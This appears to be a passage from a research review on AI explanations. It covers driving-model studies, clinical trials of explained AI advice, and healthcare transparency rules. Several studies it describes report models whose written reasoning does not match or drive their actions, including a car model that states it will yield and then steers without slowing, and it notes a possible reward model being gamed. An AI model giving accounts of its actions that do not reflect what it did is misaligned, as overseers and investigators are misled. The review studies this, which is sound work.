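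The explanations were also very repetitive, with only 258 different ones across 1,181 clips, and 36.9% of clips had an explanation that also appeared with the opposite outcome. The most common explanation, about keeping distance from the vehicle ahead, accompanied 245 paths. These ranged from 10 to 208 metres over 6.4 seconds, or average speeds of 6 to 117 km/h. The explanation may be true every time, but a reader couldn't tell from it alone whether the vehicle was in slow traffic or travelling at motorway speed.

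Feng and colleagues also found that small, deliberate changes to the camera images could turn a safe path into a collision while the explanation stayed the same word for word. A monitor that checks only the text therefore can't certify that a path is safe.

### Replacing the words

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested both agreement and causation. The researchers, from Uber AV Labs, used the CARLA driving simulator to study the models ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5. Each test scene contained one important feature, such as a pedestrian, a stopped car, a traffic light or a stop sign.

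Three language models classified what each text said about speed, and a set of rules classified what the planned path did, so that the two could be compared. The rules were lenient when the text or the path was ambiguous. ORION's text and planned path agreed 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the scene and the distance to the feature. Agreement was much lower for Alpamayo 1.5 in some scenes, at only 13% when the vehicle was 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car blocking its lane. The Alpamayo models tended to brake early, so the vehicle was already moving very slowly while the text still called for it to slow down.

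ORION's explanations were often wrong about the scene, even though they look more trustworthy on the figures above. With a pedestrian in the lane, 50% to 72% of ORION's texts mentioned something that wasn't there, compared with 17% to 21% for the Alpamayo models. Close to a red light, the ORION texts that mentioned the light gave the right colour only 54% of the time.

To test whether each model's text affects its driving plan, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the text with their own and left the images unchanged. As a control, they reinserted the model's original text by the same method. The table shows how the new text changed the distance each model planned to cover on an empty city street in the next three seconds (ORION) or two seconds (Alpamayo 1.5).

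| Replacement text | ORION (m) | Alpamayo 1.5 (m) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own text | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| A pedestrian is blocking the lane, so stop | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| The light is red, so stop | +0.22 | not tested |
| The road is clear, so accelerate | +0.17 | +0.08 |
| The word "depicts" over and over | −0.82 | not tested |

When the text said to stop for a pedestrian, ORION planned to go slightly further. In runs where the car followed these plans, its average speed rose from 6.45 to 8.17 metres per second. Text that repeated "depicts", a word from ORION's usual scene descriptions, made ORION slow down. One of its own explanations did too, and shuffling the words barely changed the effect. The text therefore influenced ORION's path, but not through what the words meant. A test that only measured whether changing the text changed the path would not have shown this.

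Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of its text. When the text described a stationary car on an empty road, the vehicle had travelled 20.1 metres less than usual after 5.9 seconds (95% confidence interval 17.1 to 23.0). On another route, it didn't finish any of its four trials, and its text described speed bumps and animals that didn't exist. When the text said instead that the road was clear, it finished every time. An investigator who read the original text would have found at least part of the cause.

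A car that follows its text will also follow the mistakes in it. Nguyen and colleagues placed obstacles in the simulated road and told Alpamayo 1.5, in text, that the road was clear. Without this text, the car always stopped. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three out of four. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane, presumably because the images were clear enough. Following the text therefore makes the explanation useful to an investigator but can also make the car more dangerous. The researchers suggest catching false statements before they reach the component that draws the path, or limiting how far the text can override the images.

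These effects are probably larger than they would be on a real road. The Alpamayo models learned from real camera images, and CARLA's artificial images may have made them rely more on text. ORION learned from CARLA, so its results don't have this problem. Alpamayo-R1 responded much more weakly than Alpamayo 1.5, with a change of only −0.04 metres for the pedestrian text. The researchers attribute the difference to the newer model's reinforcement learning, which rewarded agreement between words and actions. But Alpamayo 1.5 also had a stronger base model and more training data, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the difference.

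### Driving without the images or the reasoning

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, studied causation by training versions of the same 7-billion-weight model with different information left out. They built a dataset of about 50,000 examples from recordings of real driving, and GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for each example after seeing the path the human driver took. "Car data" in the table means the car's current speed and state, its recent movement and its route. Scores are out of 100 over three seconds. The open-loop score compares the plan with the recording, and the closed-loop score is measured while the simulated car follows its own plans.

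| Version of the model | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, car data and written reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| The same, with a contradictory decision put into its reasoning | 92.4 | 92.2 |
| Images and car data, no reasoning | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Car data only | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Images and written reasoning, no car data | 54.6 | 79.2 |

Removing either the reasoning or the images made almost no difference. The model mostly continued the car's recent movement. When the researchers mirrored that movement, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, the planned path switched sides too. In every such case they inspected, the text still gave correct reasons for the original manoeuvre. Further training with rewards for accurate paths didn't make the model depend more on its reasoning.

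This is strong evidence that these models can write sensible reasons that don't determine their paths, but weaker evidence about driving models in general. If a model with no images scores over 92, the test contains few situations in which three seconds of driving depend on what the cameras show. Written reasoning may matter more when a child runs into the road. The researchers also replaced only the final decision in the text, so the model may have relied on the scene description and analysis that came before it. Their attention measurements don't settle whether the reasoning affected the path. While the model wrote the path, about 19% of its attention in the last layer went to the reasoning, compared with 27% to the car data and 2% to the images.

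Alpamayo 1.5 followed its written explanations and these models didn't, so a court or regulator can't give all written driving explanations the same weight. Someone has to test the model that was in the car to determine how much weight its explanations deserve.

### Training the words and the path to agree

Developers can try to close the gap by rewarding agreement, as NVIDIA did with Alpamayo-R1. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, argue that comparing the words with the final action isn't enough. A model could correctly say that it will brake but invent the reason. They trained a critic, Pinocchio, to check five links:

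1. The scene description matches the images.
2. The reason follows from the description.
3. The chosen manoeuvre follows from the reason.
4. The path carries out the manoeuvre.
5. The path also fits the reason.

The researchers trained Pinocchio on the judgements of a larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87% to 95% of the examples, depending on the link. They then used Pinocchio's scores as a reward to train a driving model on scenes from the United States. The table shows results on about 20,000 recorded scenes from Germany.

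| Training | Path error (m) | Description fits the scene (%) | Path fits the reason (%) | All five links hold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 | 48.0 | 43.2 | 27.7 |
| Reward for an accurate path | 4.17 | 51.7 | 59.1 | 43.4 |
| Reward for matching an expert's reasoning | 4.28 | 76.9 | 64.8 | 57.5 |
| Rewards for an accurate path and from Pinocchio | 4.32 | 69.2 | 71.1 | 61.4 |

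Pinocchio's reward raised overall consistency by 18 percentage points over the path reward alone, with a modest increase in path error of about 16 centimetres. However, at least one link still failed in nearly four out of ten scenes. Gemini also graded the final results, so some of the gain may come from the model learning which outputs Gemini scores highly.

Foutter and colleagues expected consistent reasoning to help most with rare dangers. They used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their model both recognised the hazard and responded to it in about five scenes (7.6%), compared with about three (4.6%) for Alpamayo 1.5. They describe this difference of about two scenes as a 1.6-fold improvement. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 generated an explanation that it would yield to a cyclist, then steered without slowing down.

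Fixed rules can replace the critic if the model writes its reasoning in a form a program can read. In *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the planner fills in set fields for conditions, important objects, available lanes and intended action. A program then applies traffic rules. If the fields list an obstacle in the car's path, the action must be slowing or stopping, and if they list something uncertain, the car must not accelerate. The program also penalises braking for no stated reason.

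With these rules as part of the training reward, consistency rose from 62.2% to 97.2%, and the share of correct driving decisions rose from 70.7% to 80.1%. The same program calculated both the reward and the consistency score, so a high score was expected. On harder scenes from other sources, consistency averaged 85.2%, and it was 78.8% where the decision depended on a traffic sign.

The rules can't detect a mistake that appears in both the planner's fields and its action. If the planner misses a pedestrian, its fields list no pedestrian and its action ignores the pedestrian, so the output passes. The training examples were also biased towards agreement between reasons and actions, because a larger model chose each action first and then wrote a reason for it. The researchers reversed the order before training. Training on these examples teaches the planner to write reasons that fit actions,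 but it doesn't show that the reasons lead to the actions.

Developers can also enforce agreement while the system is running. In *Do What You Say* (2025), Wu, Li and colleagues have the model propose several sequences of actions, then use a vision-language model to pick one whose outcome matches the written plan. The text therefore influences the action, but the method requires extra computation before each choice. It also has the risk that Nguyen and colleagues found, because a wrong plan would lead the vision-language model to pick a wrong action.

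### Writing less, or nothing at all

Some developers prefer to reduce the amount of text. The planner by Yang and colleagues uses a small separate network that classifies each scene as simple or complex, and it writes out its reasoning only for complex scenes.

| Use of written reasoning | Average time (ms) | Correct decisions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 402 | 73.9 |
| Always | 520 | 77.9 |
| Only in scenes judged complex | 430 | 80.1 |

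Selective reasoning was more accurate than constant reasoning, perhaps because long explanations of an empty road led the model to react to hazards that weren't there. It was still slow, taking 430 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 6 metres.

When the network mistakes a complex scene for a simple one, an investigator has no written reasoning to examine. The network made this mistake with 6.7% of complex scenes in the main test, but with 25.1% on average in the harder outside scenes and 38.6% where the decision depended on a sign. Crashes may well be more common in scenes like these, so the record would tend to be missing when an investigator needed it.

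Other models replace text with internal codes or predictions. Tang and colleagues describe World4Drive, which predicts how a scene might develop without producing pictures or sentences, and DynVLA, which compresses the expected movement of the car and its surroundings into a set of learned codes. On one planning benchmark, ReCogDrive, which improves a path through repeated internal adjustments, scored 90.8, and AdaThinkDrive, which switches written reasoning on and off, scored 90.3. The two models differ in other ways, so the half-point difference is little evidence of which kind of reasoning is better.

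OneVL offers a fairer comparison because its codes were compared with its own written reasoning. The codes were faster and scored slightly higher, but a car at 50 km/h would still travel 62 metres in the time OneVL took to plan.

An investigator can't read such codes directly. Tang and colleagues note that the codes might represent risk or another driver's intention, but might equally represent a statistical shortcut. They suggest that future cars could use compact codes for control and produce a separate, faithful text for people. Developers would then have to show that the text matched the codes, which is the same problem as showing that an explanation matches the vehicle's path.

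### What would make the text evidence after a crash

None of these experiments tested explanations from a car driving on a public road. Nguyen and colleagues ran closed-loop tests, but with no background traffic and only a few runs per condition. Song and colleagues also ran closed-loop tests, but the other vehicles didn't react to the car. Foutter and colleagues compared plans with recordings, and Yang and colleagues' planner chooses among broad actions such as "stop" or "turn left" without producing a path. In a real drive, one late or mistaken plan changes the scene the car encounters next, and both the explanation and the path may then go wrong in ways that a single recorded scene can't reveal.

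A decisive experiment would test the exact model deployed in a car, using images like those it was trained on and simulated traffic that reacts to it. Researchers would stage crashes with known causes by hiding a cyclist from one camera, feeding the model a false speed reading, or damaging the component that draws the path. They would then record how often the model's written explanation identified the real cause.

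They would then rerun each decision several times. One rerun would reinsert the original text as a control, another would reword it without changing its meaning, and a third would replace it with a different but believable reason. A separate rerun would remove the cyclist from the scene and let the model write its own text. Tang and colleagues recommend keeping such edits realistic and judging the broad response, such as whether the car yields, instead of expecting an exact change in the path.

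If changing the stated reason changed the manoeuvre but rewording it didn't, the text helped cause the decision, and an investigator could treat an error in it as a possible cause of the crash. If only removing the cyclist changed the manoeuvre, the text would be more like a statement from a passenger, who may describe the scene correctly without knowing why the car braked. If the text never revealed a false speed reading, investigators shouldn't use the text to rule out such a reading.

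The researchers should also check whether the text helps investigators, by giving it to half of them along with the other records. Detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in correctly identified causes would take about 96 independent investigations in each group, by the approximation used earlier for treatment failures. Some of the texts should give a false reason, to test whether it misleads investigators.

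To run the same replacement test on a real crash, investigators would need the car's sensor data, its original text, the random settings used to generate the text and path, and the exact version of the software. If the company hadn't kept these, investigators could use the text to decide where to look, but they couldn't test whether the stated reason had affected the path.

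## Whether explanations help people decide better

Even a true explanation may not help the person who reads it. Researchers have measured whether explaining an AI's advice makes people like or trust the system more, whether it makes them follow the advice more, and whether it leads them to more correct decisions. One of these results can improve while another gets worse. For example, a doctor who trusts a dosing agent because it gives reasons may follow its advice when it is wrong, and a driver may dislike a message that helps them keep the car on the road.

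### Doses with no agreed right answer

In 2023, two teams showed intensive care clinicians advice from versions of the AI Clinician, the sepsis agent. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 24 clinicians each chose treatments for four patients. They had no AI for the first patient, only a recommendation for the second, a chart of the measurements behind the agent's assessment of the patient for the third, and a chart of five possible treatments for the fourth. The researchers picked moments when the agent's recommendation differed from what most doctors had done.

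On a seven-point scale, the clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful with the chart of measurements than without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.43). But they chose the agent's treatment about 42% of the time in all three conditions that showed its advice, with or without a chart, compared with 33% when they hadn't seen the advice. The study had only 24 decisions per condition, so it could have missed a moderate effect, and everyone saw the conditions in the same order.

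The clinicians thought aloud as they worked, and their comments help explain the flat average. Seven ignored the agent throughout, and two always accepted at least part of its advice. Three followed it when they were unsure and otherwise dismissed it. The other twelve chose among its recommendations, for instance accepting the fluids but not the vasopressor. One clinician had assumed that the advice depended on the pressure in a central vein, saw a kidney measurement on the chart instead, and tried to guess why. Eleven wanted more information from the bedside, for example from an ultrasound scan, which no explanation of the agent's existing data could provide.

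In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive care doctors each prescribed for 16 patients. For some patients they had no help, and for others they saw either what other doctors had prescribed, the agent's dose alone, or the agent's dose with a list of the measurements that influenced it. Seeing the agent's dose alone shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors prescribed without help, compared with 85 ml an hour when the explanation was included. The vasopressor dose shifted by the same amount with or without an explanation.

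Doctors rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and these ratings didn't predict how closely a doctor followed the explained advice. A hospital therefore can't learn much about how explanations affect prescriptions by asking doctors whether they find them useful. Doctors spent 83 seconds on a case with an explanation and 79 seconds on one with advice alone, a difference that could be due to chance, so they may barely have studied the explanations.

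Neither team could say whether the decisions improved, because nobody knows the best dose for these patients. Researchers can avoid this problem by including advice that is clearly dangerous. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, doctors in a simulated unit received both safe and unsafe suggestions, and changed their prescriptions after 46% of these suggestions (105 of 228). Doctors whose own first dose was unusual were not significantly more likely to accept unsafe advice.

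### When the model is wrong

Diagnoses are easier to mark as right or wrong. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues had 457 hospital clinicians judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' breathing failure. The clinicians first assessed two cases alone, with 73.0% accuracy. They then assessed six more with advice from an AI model, which the researchers had deliberately biased in three of the six cases. A random half of the clinicians also saw images explaining the model's predictions. The table shows how accuracy changed from 73.0%, in percentage points.

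| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered about 2.3 points of the loss, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have made no difference or may have prevented more than half of the harm. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the images highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians know that weak bones don't cause pneumonia, but some may not realize that a highlighted bone means the model is relying on the wrong features.

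Experience only partly protects radiologists from following wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested category. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

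### Reading a language model's reasoning

A language model can give reasons in sentences, which are easier to dispute than a coloured patch on an X-ray. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, which all diagnosed the same 20 cases. One group had no AI. Each of the others saw GPT-4's output in a different format: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

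| Format | Average length (words) | Model's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (points) | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 63 | 75% | 5.0 | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 209 | 65% for its first choice | 2.5 | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 | 80% | 12.2 | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning beat the single diagnosis by 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors spot and correct the model's errors, but the last column of the table gives little support for this. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with the single diagnosis, and did much worse only with the list of five.

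Part of the gain came from the model being right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (in 16 of the 20 cases, compared with 15 when it didn't). If nine in ten radiologists accept a right diagnosis, one extra correct case could raise their average by up to 4.5 points. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for the model's correctness. But the reasoning had no significant effect in the cases where the model was either right in every format or wrong in every format, although this comparison leaves out cases in which the model's help mattered more. After adjustment for decision time and text length, the lead over a single diagnosis was 2.5 points. So the reasoning may well have helped, but probably by less than 7.2 points.

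The three groups with AI found the help about equally useful despite the differences in accuracy, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown those differences either.

Citations are another way to support an answer. For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, an agent that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. 46 physicians each answered 16 skin-disease questions. After each answer, they saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

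The results are more troubling for cases in which the physician started out right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no source supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the experiment didn't assign sources at random. Physicians already persuaded by CORA's answer may have read its sources more generously, despite instructions to judge the two separately. No group saw the answers without sources, so the experiment can't show how much of the overall gain came from citations.

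A supporting citation was a useful sign that CORA's answer was correct. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions when most raters found a supporting source and on 65.8% when they didn't. A physician who relies on supported answers will therefore usually be right, but will have little reason to doubt a wrong answer that a source seems to support.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. One group had access to error-free suggestions, while researchers inserted serious mistakes into the suggestions for the other. About 70% of physicians consulted the tool, and the group with the flawed advice reasoned significantly worse. Neither the course nor the freedom to ignore ChatGPT fully protected them. But because the trial compared wrong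 advice with right advice, it doesn't show whether the accompanying reasoning made the errors more persuasive. Umerenkov and colleagues addressed that question more directly. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), they found that explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

Doctors can also be too sceptical. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. The physicians could have asked the model to justify its answers, but they gained little from using it. Some may have rejected good advice, and others may not have known what to ask.

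### Why an explanation can discourage checking

Researchers have proposed several reasons for these mixed results, and a simple model shows how they fit together. Suppose a doctor weighs up whether to check a piece of advice. Checking is worth the effort if

$$(1-p)\,q\,L>c$$

Here $p$ is the doctor's estimate of the chance that the advice is right, $q$ is the chance that a check would reveal a mistake, $L$ is the harm of following a mistake, and $c$ is the effort of checking, in the same units as the harm. In an invented example, the doctor thinks the advice is 80% likely to be right, a check would catch half of all mistakes, following a mistake does 30 units of harm, and checking takes 2 units of effort. The left side is $0.2\times0.5\times30=3$, which is more than 2, so she checks.

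Now the system adds a fluent explanation. If she takes it as a sign of competence, her estimate may rise to 90%. The left side then falls to 1.5, and she stops checking, even though the advice is no better. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment outside medicine that is consistent with this. People changed their answers more when the AI gave an explanation, but a poor explanation had as much effect as a good one. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, confident language makes doctors more deferential, but found no direct test among the studies it reviewed.

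Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on how much effort it takes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. An explanation helps if it makes verification easier. If the explanation is that the patient's potassium was high at eight that morning, the doctor can look that up in seconds. Her effort might fall from 2 units to 1, which would make checking worthwhile again even at 90% confidence. If the explanation is only that the overall picture suggests pneumonia, she would have to redo the diagnosis to check it.

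On this account, citations only partly solve the problem. The physicians using CORA could quickly see whether a textbook passage agreed with its answer, but they still had to work out whether the passage applied to the patient in the question, which takes nearly as much expertise as answering unaided. Doctors don't calculate like this, but the model yields a testable prediction. Explanations should reduce over-reliance when they point to facts the reader can check, and increase it when they only make the system sound capable.

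### What a driver has time to use

In a car, the main drawback of checking is the time it takes. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested spoken messages on 64 students in a driving simulator. The car braked by itself for hazards such as a jaywalker, and the message came about a second before it braked. One group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and a fourth heard no message.

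Students who heard only what the car was doing ran off the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard why. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" on its own made drivers feel the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to steering. Hearing only the reason made no difference compared with hearing no message. Running off the road was the only one of six safety measures with a significant result, and chance alone would produce at least one result this strong among six unrelated measures about 6% of the time.

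The message with both parts was the safest, but drivers reportedly felt worst when they heard it. The researchers attribute this to the extra mental load. The finding about mood depends on the researchers' own reading of the scores, because the printed scores run in the opposite direction to the scale the paper describes. A carmaker that chose messages by customer satisfaction might reject the safest one.

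The message's length may explain some of the discomfort. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, its seven words take nearly three seconds to say, so the car would have begun braking before the driver heard the reason. No student had to decide whether the car was right to brake, so the experiment did not test whether reasons help drivers catch a car's mistakes.

A later simulator experiment compared cars that explained a manoeuvre beforehand, explained it afterwards, gave no explanation or asked permission. According to the University of Michigan's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?*, explanations raised trust only if they came before the car acted. Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, told DBusiness, in *Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing*, that explanations after the fact "don't seem to do much" for the driver's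 trust. However, an investigator may still need those explanations a week later.

Alpamayo-R1's written reasoning would be no use to a driver in an emergency. It is about 30 words long, which takes 7.5 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. A car at 50 km/h travels about 104 metres in that time. A driver who has to take over within a few seconds can use two or three words, a sound or an arrow that directs attention to the hazard. Full sentences make more sense for a remote operator helping a car that has already stopped.

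Doctors usually have more time, but not always enough to read an explanation. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), researchers withheld the model's reasoning from primary care doctors, largely because it was too long to read before each visit. They argue that showing it would be unlikely to improve the doctors' diagnoses, but they didn't test this, and the radiologists' results give some reason to doubt it. The radiologists' explanations were much shorter. At the same reading speed, 189 words take 47 seconds to read, compared with 16 seconds for the diagnosis alone. That is manageable for one difficult scan but adds up over a day of routine ones.

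### Designs that reduce over-reliance

One remedy is to warn doctors when an AI's advice may be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. In three cases, the advice contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, averaged from the verdicts of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

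This is encouraging because the warning makes it easier to decide what to check. The trial tested the general figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which one helped. Each case also requires running three more models, and if they make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light will be green for a wrong answer.

False alarms could be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where errors are rarer than three in six. Suppose a light turns red for 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If half of the answers are wrong, 89% of red lights mark a wrong answer. If only 5% are wrong, that figure drops to 30%, and doctors may learn to ignore red lights.

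Another remedy is to have doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. This protects their independent judgement but may make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy when they came before doctors had formed a hypothesis but had little effect afterwards. However, the physicians in the CORA study had already answered each question when they used it, and they still corrected about half of their mistakes. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

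In the radiology experiment, showing several options seems to have discouraged doctors from thinking further. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop considering any others.

### A trial that would settle the matter

A better trial would fix the model's answers in advance and show the same answers to every group with AI, so that changing the format couldn't also change the model's accuracy. One group of doctors would see only the answers. A second would also see the reasoning, and a third would see text of the same length that restates the case without giving reasons. A fourth would get short pointers to facts they could check in the patient's record, and a fifth would have no AI.

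The third group separates the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of the impression it makes. If restated text led doctors to follow wrong advice as often as real reasoning did, doctors would be treating the explanation mainly as a sign of competence. If only the pointers helped doctors reject wrong advice without also rejecting more of the right advice, developers should build pointers instead.

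The cases should include the model's own mistakes as well as planted ones, at roughly the rate doctors would meet them in practice. They could also include treatment decisions, with doses that experts have labelled safe or unsafe. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* piloted six sepsis cases with such labels, and other doctors agreed with the labels 93% of the time.

A trial with realistic error rates has to be large. Detecting a fall in over-reliance from 30% to 20% takes about 300 decisions about wrong advice in each group, by the approximation used earlier for treatment failures. If each doctor sees 20 cases and the model is wrong in two, each group needs at least 150 doctors, whereas the radiology experiment had 23 in its reasoning group.

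A driving study would need a simulated car that sometimes makes mistakes, such as braking for a shadow or missing a cyclist. Researchers would vary the length of each explanation and how many seconds before the manoeuvre it was given, and would make some of the stated reasons false. They would count how often drivers took over when they should have and how often they intervened when the car was right. Remote operators could be given the same scenes with the car stopped, to test whether longer explanations help without time pressure.

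## What healthcare rules require

Healthcare rules impose four kinds of duty on hospitals and software makers: to explain a decision, to keep records of what a system did, to let people oversee it, and to show evidence that it performs well. These duties apply whether or not explanations help doctors make better decisions. Regulators call most of them "transparency", so a transparency rule may not require anyone to give the reasons for a particular dose.

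| Rule | Kind of duty | Who has it | Does it bind now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption for decision support | Explain | Makers who want to avoid device rules | Yes, but the regulator's guidance on it doesn't |
| US medical device rules | Evidence, records | Makers, and hospitals for some incident reports | Yes |
| US certification rule for health records | Evidence | Developers of record software | Took effect in January 2025; repeal proposed in December 2025 |
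| California SB 1120 | Oversight | Health insurers | Yes |
| Illinois HB 1806 | Oversight | Mental health services | Yes |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Evidence | Makers | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Records | Makers and hospitals | For devices, from 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Evidence, with some explanation | Makers | For devices, from 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Oversight | Makers and hospitals | For devices, from 2 August 2028 |
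| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Explain | Users of certain listed systems | Those systems' rules start on 2 December 2027 |
| UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Evidence | Makers | Yes |
| UK National Commission's recommendations | Mainly evidence and oversight | Makers, hospitals and regulators | No |

Only two of these rules are mainly about explaining a decision. Software makers can avoid the first by following the ordinary device rules instead, and the second doesn't cover most medical devices.

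### The US exemption for advice that doctors can check

Under US law, software intended to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some decision support, and the FDA explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the version dated 29 January, lists four criteria that exempt software has to meet:

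1. It doesn't process medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a laboratory result or a guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

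The fourth criterion is close to a duty to explain, but makers don't have to meet it. Software that fails it is a device, which the maker can still sell after satisfying the device rules.

The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth criterion by stating who the software is for, listing its inputs, and describing in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and identify missing data. The FDA applies this guidance to complex and proprietary software too, so makers can't cite trade secrets as a reason to omit the basis for the software's recommendations. Makers may use a different approach if it also allows independent review of that basis.

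In the FDA's examples, a program that lists treatments for kidney failure can qualify if it shows how the patient's details match the criteria in a practice guideline. A program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram doesn't qualify, even though its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The doctor can't tell which inputs the program considered, whether the developers tested it on independent data, or which key variables influenced the recommendation.

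### Whether a model's written reasoning would count

The FDA's guidance mentions AI only in passing, as one of several methods a maker might describe. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the guidance silent on AI. It is therefore unclear whether a language model's written reasoning would let a doctor review the "basis" for its advice, which depends largely on what "basis" means.

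If the rules require the evidence that supports the advice, written reasoning can help, because a doctor can look up a cited guideline or test result. Most of the FDA's recommendations fit this reading, because they concern guidelines, studies and facts about the patient.

But the FDA also wants doctors to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, and it faults the mammogram program for not revealing the key variables. This sounds more like a request for the cause of the recommendation. A model's written reasoning is poor evidence of that cause, since planted hints have often changed medical models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. A maker would be more likely to satisfy the FDA if it linked each recommendation to sources a doctor can check and separately tested which inputs change the advice.

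Even perfectly faithful reasoning wouldn't be enough for urgent decisions. The FDA doesn't consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. It also says that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. Covington notes that the FDA moved the limit on time-critical software from the third criterion to the fourth without defining "time-critical", and National Law Review notes that at least one passage still links it to the third. Software for urgent decisions is still a device, whichever of the two criteria applies.

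The steroid-dosing agent is a borderline case because it makes one recommendation a day. The FDA's examples of exempt software include a program that reads a hospital patient's daily blood tests and suggests several options for intravenous fluids. A steroid agent that offered several doses, with the evidence for each, would look similar. However, its patients have a life-threatening illness, and the FDA treats a sepsis alarm as time-critical. The maker would need to ask the FDA before relying on the exemption.

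### What US device makers and insurers have to disclose

Once software counts as a medical device, its maker's main duty is to show evidence that it is safe and effective. In June 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published guiding principles on transparency for machine-learning devices. They recommend telling users about a device's purpose, development, performance and limitations, and about its logic when that information is available. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance that includes a sample model card, which is a short summary of a model's purpose, data and test results. Neither document is binding, and a model card describes the product without explaining individual decisions, such as why one patient received a particular dose.

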